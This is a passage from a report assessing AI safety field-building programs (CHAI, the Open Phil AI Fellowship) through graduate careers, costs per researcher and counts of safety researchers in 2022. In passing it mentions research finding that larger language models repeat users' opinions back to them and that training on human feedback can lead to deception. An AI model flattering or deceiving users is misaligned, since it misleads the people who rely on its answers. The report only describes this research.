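Judging by their jobs and research, three of the nine work mainly on AI safety in the narrow sense: Hadfield-Menell, Hendrycks, and Shah, who is on DeepMind's safety team. Gates does field-building rather than technical research at FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit that Gleave founded. Fisac and Sadigh study how robots can act safely around people, which is AI safety in the broad sense, though some of their work on learning human preferences is close to alignment. Milli studies the effects of social media algorithms. Three in nine is a low retention rate for a center devoted to AI safety, but several of the nine were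 only loosely connected with it.

### Whom did CHAI bring into the field?

Only Milli and Hendrycks applied to Berkeley after CHAI was founded, and both also held the Open Phil AI Fellowship. The other seven had started their doctorates, or at least applied for them, before Open Philanthropy awarded the launch grant, as the length of a US PhD would suggest. CHAI could therefore affect them only by changing what they worked on.

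CHAI can't have changed much for Sadigh. She entered Berkeley in 2012, worked in another professor's lab and graduated within about a year of CHAI's launch. She was connected to CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan. Russell points out that 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 were on topics directly related to CHAI's goals, but she wrote most of these as a professor at Stanford. They show that she and CHAI have similar interests, but this is weak evidence that her interests came from CHAI.

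Fisac is a more plausible case. He became interested when he took Russell's course on human-compatible AI, and he later attended CHAI's seminar and wrote papers on assistance games. But he took the course in spring 2016, some months before the launch grant, so his initial interest should be credited to Russell's teaching, though CHAI may have sustained it.

Shah comes closest to the kind of student Daniel Dewey had in mind when he argued for redirecting people already in the pipeline. Shah began his doctorate on programming languages, switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017, in his fourth year. By 2020 he had a job at DeepMind. CHAI gave him supervisors and colleagues, without whom changing fields in his fourth year would have been hard. Even in his case, though, CHAI did not supply the motive, because he was already convinced that the subject was important.

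Hadfield-Menell's career shows how slowly a university produces a new supervisor. He came to Berkeley in 2013 with a master's degree from MIT. He turned to AI safety under Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, and was first author on the papers on assistance games and the off switch. He also organised workshops at the main machine-learning conferences and advised students elsewhere who wanted to enter the field. MIT then hired him as an assistant professor. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person to win a post at a major university with a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI.

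He took up the post in July 2021, eight years after starting his doctorate and too late for a new student of his to graduate by the end of 2022. CHAI deserves only part of the credit for his training, since he had been at Berkeley for three years when it opened and had already done the first work on assistance games.

Going by the dates in its list, CHAI still had about 20 PhD students at the end of 2022, and their profiles suggest that around a dozen worked on AI safety in the narrow sense. With the three graduates, that makes about 15 researchers. Many had been interested in the subject before they arrived. Rachel Freedman, for example, had helped to run a discussion society on existential risk at Oxford, and Daniel Filan had written about AI systems that modify themselves. If half of the 15 would have found another way into AI safety, which is a guess, CHAI had added seven or eight researchers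 by the end of 2022, most of them still students. The estimate leaves out postdocs, interns and people elsewhere who were influenced by the courses, workshops and book.

### Cost per student and per graduate

CHAI's grants show roughly what this cost Open Philanthropy, but not the full cost of training a student, because others paid part of it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch grant, per student per year | $1.11 million ÷ 25 students | About $44,000 |
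| The same, with the 2019 supplement and the $705,000 to BERI | $1.56 million ÷ 25 students | About $63,000 |
| Renewal, per student per year | $2.39 million ÷ 20 students | About $120,000 |
| Direct grants to the end of 2022, per graduate | $10.5 million ÷ 9 graduates | About $1.2 million |
| The same, per additional researcher | $10.5 million ÷ 7.5 researchers | About $1.4 million |

The first two rows use the headcount from 2020. CHAI had fewer students in its early years, so the average cost over the whole grant was higher. The $10.5 million in the last two rows is the launch grant, the supplement and two years of the renewal, assuming CHAI spent the renewal evenly from January 2021.

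All five figures leave out the professors' university salaries, the money from DARPA, FLI, Leverhulme and other donors, and any wages students earned as teaching assistants. They also leave out fellowships that students won themselves, such as one from the Hertz Foundation that Russell mentions and one from the US Department of Defense on CHAI's list. Only the figure in the second row includes the grants to BERI.

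The $44,000 figure is therefore too low to use for planning. It is well below even the $60,000 a year of a typical FLI grant, so CHAI must have covered a good part of the cost from other sources. A funder starting a similar center somewhere without Berkeley's professors and outside fellowships would have had to pay more.

Dividing the $10.5 million by the nine graduates gives a misleading cost per graduate, because the money also paid for postdocs, staff and the early years of students who graduated later, and the nine had done much of their training before CHAI existed. For a continuing program, it is better to multiply the yearly cost of a student by the median 5.8 years a doctorate takes. At about $63,000 a year, a doctorate costs about $363,000, close to the estimate for FLI's money. At the renewal's $120,000 a year, it costs almost $700,000, although that figure includes a share of the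 cost of postdocs and staff.

### CHAI since 2022

In September 2026, CHAI listed ten faculty, seven research fellows and 20 PhD students. Seven of the students had started in 2019 or 2020 and some have probably left, so the true number may be closer to 13. CHAI has admitted fewer students lately. The list includes three from 2024 and one from 2025, compared with a record six in 2020. The center has stayed about the same size or shrunk, even though the renewal doubled its yearly income from Open Philanthropy. The five-year renewal would have ended around January 2026.

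Open Philanthropy has also funded neighbouring groups at Berkeley. Its grants database lists $775,000 for Dragan's own lab and $2,587,634 over three years for computing in the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate. CHAI's headcount therefore leaves out some of the growth in AI safety at Berkeley.

The most recent yearly figure for research output appears to be Russell's count of 32 papers by CHAI's students in the 12 months to April 2023. The earlier count of 54 covered a longer period and more people, so comparing the two does not show whether output rose or fell.

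The students who finished after 2022 have gone into AI safety more often than the first nine. Gleave runs FAR AI. Sam Toyer joined OpenAI's model safety team, and Scott Emmons, who studied how training on human feedback can lead to deception, went to Google DeepMind. Filan manages research at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Lawrence Chan went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. CHAI gives starting years only for Gleave and Toyer, who both entered Berkeley after the center opened. A funder who judged CHAI by its graduates at the end of 2022 would have missed most of the people the center itself had recruited.

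CHAI also offered internships, a shorter form of training. Alex Turner interned there while he was a PhD student at Oregon State University, returned as a research fellow in 2022 and then joined Google DeepMind to work on alignment. At least three other interns, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li, later became PhD students at CHAI. All of them were already interested enough in AI or safety to apply for an internship, so CHAI may have sped up their careers more than it changed them.

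A second generation of researchers has also begun to appear. Erdem Bıyık received his PhD under Sadigh at Stanford in 2022, spent a year at Berkeley as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, and became a professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum studied with Hadfield-Menell at MIT before starting a doctorate at CHAI in 2024, eight years after the launch grant.

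## What did the Open Phil AI Fellowship produce?

Through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, Open Philanthropy paid PhD students directly, wherever they were studying, whereas CHAI's funders paid professors, most of them at one university. Daniel Dewey, who had mentioned plans for a fellowship in 2017, was the grant investigator for the first class in May 2018. Four more classes followed, the last in April 2022.

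### Terms and selection

Each year, a fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research expenses, and full tuition and fees. The National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship stipend was $34,000 at the time. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for graduate students at UC Santa Barbara. A student about to start a doctorate could therefore get five years of support, worth $250,000 not counting tuition, while one chosen at the end of the second year would get three years, worth $150,000.

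The fifth-year limit fell short of the US median of 5.8 years for a computer science doctorate. Bergal (2021) posted the last call for applications, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, to a mailing list for women in machine learning. The call offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal. Unlike the National Science Foundation's award, the fellowship was open to full-time students in any country.

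Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a central focus of research. Applicants did not have to commit to working on safety. The 2020 call was open to students interested in "any research topic within AI", and Open Philanthropy left the fellows to decide which research was most valuable, so they could spend the whole award on work unrelated to safety.

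Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to become a community. It planned to bring them together once or twice a year to learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests. The pandemic presumably disrupted these meetings for the 2020 class, which won its awards that May.

Open Philanthropy used a different standard to choose recipients for a smaller grant in 2018, when it gave two AI students scholarships worth about $159,000 in total over two years. It described the money as support for "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers" in technical AI safety. The fellowship was less targeted and funded very able students with an interest in AI's long-term effects, in the hope that they would find useful work on their own.

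### Five classes

The amounts below are commitments over five years, which Open Philanthropy adjusted as tuition costs and exchange rates became clearer.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share accepted | Amount | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Over 180 | 3.9% | $1,135,000, later $1,245,000 | $162,000, later $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | Over 175 | 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
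| 2020 | 10 | Over 380 | 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5, later 4 | 397 | 1.3% | $1,300,000, later $1,000,000 | $260,000, later $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not published | Unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The acceptance rates for the first three classes are slight overestimates, because Open Philanthropy reported only a minimum number of applicants. Across the first four rounds, it chose 30 people from more than 1,130 applications, or about 2.7%. Some students may have applied more than once. The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020 and was highest in 2021, when the class was smallest.

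Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1,300,000 for 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* now gives a total of four fellows and $1,000,000 but still includes profiles of five. One of the five probably declined the award or gave it up early, since the $300,000 difference is more than the average cost of a fellow in that class.

Cost per fellow varied mostly with how many years of the doctorate remained. The 2018 average of $178,000 would cover about three and a half years of stipend and research money even if tuition were free, so most of that class must have been well into their PhDs. The 2022 average is low partly because FLI paid half the cost of five fellows. If the $1,840,000 is only Open Philanthropy's share, it covered the equivalent of 8.5 full fellowships at about $216,000 each.

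### Where the first 25 fellows went

The first three classes are the fairest test of the program, since their members had two and a half to four and a half years to produce work by the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy's profiles describe the fellows only at the time of the award. The work listed for 2022 comes from general knowledge of their publications and jobs, so it is less certain than the rest of the table.

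The table sorts the fellows by their main work at the end of 2022, not by what they told Open Philanthropy when they applied. Work on robustness, interpretability, fairness, reliability or human preferences counts as safety only in the broad sense, unless the person's work as a whole aimed mainly to prevent catastrophe.

| Fellow | Class | University, with year of PhD if published | Research subject at award | Main work at the end of 2022 |
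|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety in the narrow sense** | | | | |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2020 | Berkeley, second | Components of safe AI | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Ethan Perez | 2020 | New York University | Systems that answer questions people cannot | Safety research, Anthropic |
| **Safety in the broad sense only** | | | | |
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Stanford, second | Provably reliable and fair machine learning | Robustness, assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
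| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | ETH Zurich | Robots that learn safely | Safe learning for machines, Bosch |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Oxford | Understanding neural networks | Interpretability and teaching, Princeton |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | MIT, first | Robust and reliable learning | The same, PhD student |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | MIT | Robustness, privacy and bias | Interpretability, in industry |
| Lydia T. Liu | 2019 | Berkeley | Reliability and social impact | Social effects of machine learning, postdoc |
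| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | Stanford, second | Interpretability | Values and power in AI research, PhD student |
| Smitha Milli | 2019 | Berkeley, second | Learning what people want from imperfect behaviour | Effects of social media algorithms, postdoc |
| Alex Tamkin | 2020 | Stanford | Understanding and guiding general-purpose models | The same, PhD student |
| Frances Ding | 2020 | Berkeley | Reliability and fairness | Fairness, PhD student |
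| Leqi Liu | 2020 | Carnegie Mellon | Inferring human preferences | The same, PhD student |
| Peter Henderson | 2020 | Stanford | Robust decisions, law and policy | AI and law, PhD student |
| Stanislav Fort | 2020 | Stanford | Science of deep learning | Language models and robustness, in industry |
| **Other work** | | | | |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Oxford | Methods for statistical inference | Machine-learning methods, assistant professor, Toronto |
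| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | MIT | How people acquire and understand language | Language and the brain, MIT |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | Berkeley, about to start | Flexible problem-solving | Planning with generative models, PhD student |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | Strategic reasoning in games | Game-playing AI, Meta |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Oxford | Very large neural networks | Chief executive, Cohere |
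| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Berkeley | Learning in changing environments | Learning theory and control, postdoc |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | Stanford, about to start | Language for agents that work with people | Robot learning, PhD student |
| Clare Lyle | 2020 | Oxford | Theory of generalization | Reinforcement learning, DeepMind |
| Cody Coleman | 2020 | Stanford | Making machine learning cheaper | Co-founder, Coactive AI |
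| Dami Choi | 2020 | Toronto | Faster, more reliable training | The same, PhD student |

By this rule, two of the 25 (8%) worked on safety in the narrow sense, 13 in the broad sense only, and ten on something else. Calling the 8% a retention rate is slightly unfair, since few of the 25 had been working on catastrophic risk to begin with.

Several cases are debatable. Fort spent part of 2021 and 2022 at Anthropic, where he co-authored papers on making language models helpful and harmless. Tamkin studied how to steer general-purpose models, which is close to alignment. Karamcheti told Open Philanthropy that he wanted agents to act safely in different environments, but most of his research was on how robots learn and use language.

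The total depends heavily on the counting rule. The cost column shows the full $5.87 million committed to the three classes divided by the number of fellows counted, although some of that money was still unspent at the end of 2022.

| Rule | Fellows counted | Share of the 25 | Money committed per fellow counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow sense at the end of 2022, and no sign of safety work at the award | 0 | 0% | Undefined |
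| Narrow sense at the end of 2022 | 2 | 8% | $2.9 million |
| The same, plus a generous count of later moves into safety | 5 | 20% | $1.2 million |
| Narrow sense or a neighbouring technical subject at the end of 2022 | 11 | 44% | $530,000 |
| Broad sense at the end of 2022 | 15 | 60% | $390,000 |

Including fellows who worked on neighbouring subjects (robustness, safe learning, interpretability, human preferences and the behaviour of general-purpose models) adds nine people to Hendrycks and Perez. This count leaves out Ding, Henderson, Kalluri and Lydia Liu, who worked mainly on fairness, law or the social effects of AI.

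The fellowship's influence is less clear in the three later moves than in the first two cases. Tamkin joined Anthropic in 2023 and studied the social effects of its models. Choi went to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Henderson became a professor at Princeton, where he studies, among other things, how easily further training can remove a language model's safeguards. The fellowship may have had little to do with these moves, since all three came after the large language models of 2022 and 2023 had drawn many other people towards safety.

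### Papers and professors

Some of the research was influential in AI safety. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to write large numbers of test questions for other language models, and found, among other things, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks and three co-authors, set out a research agenda that presented safety as a set of ordinary machine-learning problems, which made it easier for students outside the existing safety groups to take part.

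The fellowship deserves less credit for papers that were finished or nearly finished when the fellows received their awards. Ilyas and his colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* in May 2019, the month he became a fellow. They argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because it relies on patterns that help it make predictions but that people can't see. Adebayo's best-known paper came out the year before his award. It showed that some popular methods of explaining a neural network's decisions give much the same answer for an untrained network as for a trained one.

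The program was better at picking future professors than at producing safety researchers. Maddison and Raghunathan had research faculty posts by the end of 2022. Henderson and Lydia Liu later became professors at Princeton, Simchowitz at Carnegie Mellon and Leqi Liu at the University of Texas at Austin. At least six of the 25 fellows therefore became faculty, a high proportion for a group of PhD students. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* lists Maddison, who had received his own award two years earlier, as one of Choi's supervisors.

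Most of these professors started too late to have trained anyone by the end of 2022, and only some of them supervise work relevant to catastrophic risk. The fellowship may still have made it easier for students in their departments to find a supervisor who takes the subject seriously. Dewey had complained in 2017 that such supervisors were scarce.

About ten of the 25 fellows were still students at the end of 2022, mainly from the 2019 and 2020 classes. Others, including Gomez and Brown, had left for companies. Gomez's firm, Cohere, sells language models. Brown moved from Meta to OpenAI in 2023 and worked on models that reason at length before they answer.

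### Did the fellowship change what people worked on?

The fellowship did not put more people into PhD programs, at least directly. Open Philanthropy stated the year of study for only seven of the 25 fellows. Two of those seven, Janner and Karamcheti, had not started their PhDs, but both already had places. Seventeen of the 25 were at Stanford, Berkeley or Oxford, and a student at a leading American department would normally have had tuition and a stipend from another source.

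Open Philanthropy did not try to select students in financial need. Bergal wrote that students with existing funding were welcome to apply if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. For these students, the award's main benefit was the freedom to choose a subject that no professor's grant covered. It is unknown how many fellows used that freedom to change subject.

Hendrycks and Perez, the two clear successes, had chosen their direction before they won the fellowship. Open Philanthropy's profile of Hendrycks at the time of the award described research on safe AI and on measuring whether a model's behaviour matches human values. Perez wanted to build systems that could answer questions no person can answer, which raises the problem of how people can check answers they could not have found themselves. He had published a paper in 2019 on training models to find the most persuasive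 evidence for an answer, an idea with roots in safety research. The fellowship may have let them pursue this work faster, or with less pressure to do something conventional.

Milli, by contrast, was at CHAI, and her profile in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* described a wish to make machine-learning systems "more value-aligned", but by 2022 she worked mainly on social media. Her work on what users really want from a recommendation system grew fairly naturally out of her earlier research. Her case shows why fellows' interests at the time of an award are a poor substitute for a count of how many work on safety several years later.

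The fellows overlapped a good deal with the people FLI and CHAI supported. Hendrycks and Milli are also CHAI graduates. Percy Liang, who supervised Raghunathan, and Stefano Ermon, who co-supervised Kalluri, each had a 2015 FLI grant. Adding up each program's researchers would therefore count some people twice.

Open Philanthropy could have learned more by tracking the applicants it rejected. If strong candidates who narrowly missed an award went into safety as often as the fellows did, the money had little effect on careers. No such comparison appears to have been published. Without one, the number of additional safety researchers from the first three classes could be from zero to two at the end of 2022, and one is a reasonable guess. If it was one, the fellowship would have cost $5.87 million per additional researcher, about four times the estimate for CHAI. Comparing the two this way is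 harsh on the fellowship, because it gives no value to the other 24 doctorates or to anyone who moved into safety later.

### More safety researchers in the later classes

The later classes focused more on safety. The profiles in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* cover reliability, robotics, games and language, but none focuses mainly on alignment or the safety of advanced AI. One of the eight profiles from 2019 does (Milli), as do three of the ten from 2020 (Hendrycks, Perez and Leqi Liu) and two of the five from 2021 (Collin Burns and Tan Zhi-Xuan).

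Burns started his PhD at Berkeley in 2021. In December 2022, during his second year, he and three colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, an attempt to determine from a model's internal activity, rather than its output, whether it represents a statement as true. The safety paper was widely discussed, which supports Dewey's view that funding students can produce benefits well before they graduate.

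In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, eight of the 11 profiles were mainly about alignment or keeping advanced systems safe. Part of the shift toward these topics came from FLI, which co-funded five of the eight. Students had also become more willing to describe their work as alignment, which is easier than changing their research. But the 2022 fellows generally had experience that supported the label. Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Lauro Langosco had all been interns at CHAI, and Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of a PhD there.

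Two of the 2022 fellows, Langosco and Usman Anwar, were students of David Krueger at Cambridge. Krueger was still a graduate student when he took part in the 2016 colloquium series, but by 2022 he had students working on alignment. Open Philanthropy and FLI could now give fellowships to students whose professors already knew the subject, which had hardly been possible in 2016.

The 2022 awards came too late to explain what their holders were doing at the end of that year. Gleave had chosen his subject long before, and Cassidy Laidlaw deferred his fellowship until 2023. Across all five classes, 12 fellows were working on safety in the narrow sense at the end of 2022, if the 2021 and 2022 fellows were doing what their profiles described. Five of the 12 were at Berkeley with CHAI connections. If the award made the difference for one in four, which is a guess and probably generous for the 2022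 class, the program had added three researchers by then.

### An outside evaluation

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere 2022) is the main published attempt to judge the fellowship from outside. Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, asked six people to compare the value of nine grants, including the one for the first class of fellows. The six were friends or colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who knew something about AI safety. One was Daniel Filan, then a PhD student at CHAI.

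Their task was to estimate how much good each grant had done compared with what would have happened without it. This is the right comparison for a funder, because it gives little credit for funding even a brilliant project that would have found money elsewhere. Each participant first compared the grants in pairs, for example judging one to be 5 to 20 times as valuable as another. For a second method, Sempere gave them the grants sorted into five groups. They compared the grants within each group, then the groups with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. After seeing both sets of results, they made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour, and guessed again.

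Most participants attributed a large share of the value to a single grant. Before the discussion, one assigned 71% to a grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford and 21% to the scholarships for two students, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. That left about 8% for the other seven grants, including the fellowship, so the fellowship's share was at most 8% unless some of the others had negative value. The fellowship had received about 27% of the money. By this participant's estimates, a dollar spent on the two scholarships did at least 19 times as much good as a dollar spent on the fellowship.

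Other judgments were more favorable. In the pairwise comparisons, one participant thought the fellows' research was worth 10 to 20 times as much as a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts. The fellowship cost about 11 times as much as that grant, so by that estimate the two were roughly equal value for money. The same participant rated the Oxford grant 20 to 50 times as valuable as the fellowship, partly because Oxford's work seemed less likely to have happened without the grant.

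None of these numbers should carry much weight. Each participant spent two to three hours on all nine grants, and the briefing Sempere had given them included some of his own opinions. Many of their estimates from the two methods did not overlap, though four out of five did for the fellowship. The participants agreed more after the discussion, but Sempere considered this only weak evidence of accuracy because people in a group also tend to defer to each other. The published results for the fellowship contain at least one error, because one participant's final median was 35 on a scale meant to total about 100, but the range given for the same estimate was 250 to 320.

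Sempere recommended slower methods for important decisions, such as working out each step by which a grant might reduce risk. His exercise also covered only the seven fellows of 2018, the class that did the least safety research, so it cannot show whether the later awards were worthwhile.

### After 2022

Open Philanthropy named no classes after 2022. In November 2025, its list of grants under the program, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, still ended with that year. By the latest figures, Open Philanthropy had committed about $8.7 million to the five classes.

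The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its own fellowships for PhD students and postdocs in 2021 and made the first awards in 2022. Unlike Open Philanthropy's open call, FLI's *Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* is for students who plan to work on preventing AI catastrophes that could threaten humanity as a whole. It also accepts existing PhD students who would otherwise have no funding for such research, which makes the money more likely to change what they do.

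The last deadline for the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship was 21 November 2025. The institute praises its fellows in *Fellowships* for advancing research and joining leading institutions, but it has decided not to take applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the program's direction.

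## How many safety researchers were there by 2022, and how many came through universities?

About 300 researchers worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, according to the two most detailed estimates, though the true number could easily have been half or twice that. A cohort of 100 more researchers would therefore have made the field about a third larger.

### Two estimates of the field

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that 21 organisations and research groups had a total of 197 full-time technical researchers. He counted only researchers whose work was meant to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, which is close to the narrow sense of AI safety. He used staff pages where he could. Otherwise he asked employees, looked at LinkedIn or, for DeepMind and OpenAI, counted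 the people named on safety publications.

He then added 80 people under "other". To find them, he took everyone who had posted in roughly the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, and removed those who worked at one of the 21. This left independent researchers, master's and PhD students, and trainees on short programs such as MATS. The total was 277, which he rounded to 300.

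McAleese got his range of 99 to 558 by adding up all his low guesses and all his high ones. If his errors at different organisations were unrelated, they would partly cancel out and the range would be much narrower. But a stricter or looser view of what counts as safety research would move every figure in the same direction. He also collected other estimates from 2022, which ran from 100 to 200. Benjamin Todd, for example, estimated that there were about 100 researchers, up from about 30 in 2017.

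80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, raised its own estimate in December 2022 from 300 people to 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. That figure includes people working on strategy, governance and advocacy. About three-quarters of the 400, or 300, did technical research. According to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, the increase came from a better estimate and did not reflect growth in the field. The final figure is an average of three methods:

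| Method | Technical researchers (mean) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded in the AI Watch database | 196 | 76–536 |
| Organisations plus a share of academic research | 580 | 125–1,848 |
| McAleese's list, slightly reclassified | 267 | 110–552 |

The geometric mean of the three estimates is about 312. This is close to McAleese's figure, but the match is limited support for it because his list is one of the three methods. The other two average about 337 but differ by a factor of three, mainly because they include different amounts of academic work.

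The *AI Watch* database (Rice 2024) lists people connected with organisations that claim to work on AI safety, whatever their jobs. It includes 363 people at OpenAI, most of whom did not work on safety, so 80,000 Hours had to guess what share of each organisation to count.

### McAleese's 2025 update

McAleese repeated his count in September 2025 and found about 600 technical researchers, roughly double his 2022 figure. He also revised his estimates for earlier years, but these are too high because he assumed that every organisation had been its 2025 size since the year it was founded. For example, his estimates give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers from 2010.

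On this assumption, the field had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016. McAleese's earlier model gave fewer than 50, and AI Impacts had counted about a dozen at the four main employers. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 objected that the estimate of about 50 researchers for that year should be 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that it was too high.

The groups on the new list that already existed in 2022 add up to between 370 and 400 people for that year. But this figure includes 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, whereas McAleese estimated 15 at the time. The new curve is therefore a poor reason to raise the 2022 total.

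### University researchers the lists leave out

The 2025 list suggests that McAleese's first list missed people in universities, because it adds eight university groups that, by his dates, already existed in 2022. They include Sharon Li's group at Wisconsin, David Bau's at Northeastern and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Together the eight groups had about 70 researchers in 2025, many of whom work on reliability, interpretability or security, which is AI safety only in the broad sense. If a third of the 70 were already working on safety in the narrow sense in 2022, which is a guess, the total for that year would rise from 277 to 300.

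Professors who divide their time between safety and other research are also hard to count. Percy Liang at Stanford and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal had both received money for safety research since 2017, but neither group is on McAleese's 2022 list. Some of their students may be among his 80 others if they posted on the Alignment Forum, but many academics have no reason to post there.

One reader of the 80,000 Hours estimate objected to counting people who work "directly" on existential risk. The reader argued that many other researchers do technically indistinguishable work, and that such counts risk making them feel that they don't belong. This is a good argument against using the totals to judge how much useful research exists. But a funder who wants to know how many people entered the field because of a grant still has to decide whom to count.

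Researchers are difficult to count even at a well-known center. McAleese first estimated that CHAI had 30, then lowered this to 25 after readers commented. In 2025 he put the number at 10, and someone at CHAI told him that about 18 would be right.

### Where the researchers worked

Sorting McAleese's 2022 figures by type of employer shows how small the university groups were.

| Employer | Main groups | Researchers | Share |
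|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | CHAI (25), Future of Humanity Institute (10), Bowman (8), Steinhardt (8), Krueger (7), three others (10) | 68 | 25% |
| Companies | DeepMind (20), OpenAI (20), Anthropic (15), Conjecture (10), GoodAI (10), two others (6) | 81 | 29% |
| Nonprofits | Redwood Research (12), MIRI (10), Center for AI Safety (10), FAR AI (10), two others (6) | 48 | 17% |
| Other | Independent researchers, students and trainees | 80 | 29% |

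The university share was higher than 25%, because the 80 people in the last row include students. If between a quarter and half of them were at universities, and the groups that McAleese missed had 23 people, then universities had 111 to 131 of about 300 researchers, or 37% to 44%. CHAI probably had fewer than 25 researchers in the narrow sense, which would lower the share slightly.

These figures show where people worked, not where they trained. Many researchers at companies and nonprofits also had doctorates, often in subjects unrelated to safety.

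### How many had passed through the early programs?

Nobody has published a full list of the 300, so the number who had been through CHAI, the Open Phil AI Fellowship or an FLI-funded group has to be estimated by adding separate counts. CHAI had about 15 graduates and PhD students working on safety in the narrow sense at the end of 2022. The fellowship had 12, but five of them had CHAI connections, so it adds seven. The generous estimate for FLI's first round was 13 researchers, or 12 after subtracting one for the overlap between Russell's project and CHAI. Together, these counts give a total of about 34.

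This count leaves out CHAI's professors, postdocs and former interns. A small sample of named researchers gives some idea of how many people it misses. Rice lists 199 people who have held positions at two or more organisations. The sample starts with all 22 people on that list who have a link to the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or Redwood Research, four nonprofits founded in 2021 or 2022. Six were board members, advisers or support staff, which leaves 16 researchers.

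Seven of the 16 had been through at least one of the three programs:

- Beth Barnes, Lawrence Chan and Scott Emmons had been at CHAI.
- Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks had been at CHAI and also held the fellowship.
- Ethan Perez held the fellowship.
- Paul Christiano had a 2015 FLI grant.

The other nine were Jun Shern Chan, Jacob Hilton, Tomasz Korbak, Tao Lin, Ian McKenzie, Buck Shlegeris, Ben Weinstein-Raun, Thomas Woodside and Daniel Ziegler.

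Seven in 16 is 44%, but that share is far too high for the field as a whole, because a position at CHAI counts as one of the two affiliations that put a person on the list, and most of the four nonprofits were in or near Berkeley. The sample is more useful as a check on the total of 34. That total includes five of the seven, but it omits Barnes and may omit Christiano. If it omits other people at the same rate, the true number is between about 40 and 48.

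These figures are rough, but 35 to 50 of the 300 researchers, or 12% to 17%, had probably passed through one of the three programs. But the earlier estimates for the three programs add up to only about two dozen additional researchers at most.

### Other university grants before 2020

Open Philanthropy also made at least five grants of more than $1 million each to professors between 2017 and 2019, apart from its support for CHAI. They totaled $7.4 million, slightly more than FLI's first round of grants.

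Liang received $1,337,600 over four years. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes a plan for him to spend about 20% of his research time on safety, with about three graduate students. The topics included defending machine-learning systems against deliberate attacks and getting them to detect when their outputs are unreliable. He had earlier received a $25,000 planning grant, which paid for the time he spent discussing the project with Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $1.5 million over three years.

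At Berkeley, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan received $1,450,016 for a four-year project on how robots misbehave when their designers specify the wrong objective. Each professor planned to spend about 20% of their time on it, with help from four graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). In November 2018, Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar received $1,145,000 over three years for work on robustness and interpretability. The money was for PhD students and summer undergraduates, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*.

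The seven students at Stanford and in Levine and Dragan's project cost just under $100,000 each per year, including the professors' time. At the same rate, all five grants would have supported about 20 students at once. Some of these students probably also appear in CHAI's figures, because Dragan and Abbeel were among CHAI's founding partners. Many of the topics were safety only in the broad sense, so adding all 20 students to the narrow count would overstate it.

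The largest of the five grants, made in July 2017, gave the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila), a leading academic center for deep learning, $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) says these were the amounts the professors thought they could use productively. Open Philanthropy especially wanted to reach Bengio's students, because many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time in his lab before moving on.

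Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy expected not to renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. It later gave Mila another $2 million over two years for safety research, which suggests that it was reasonably satisfied.

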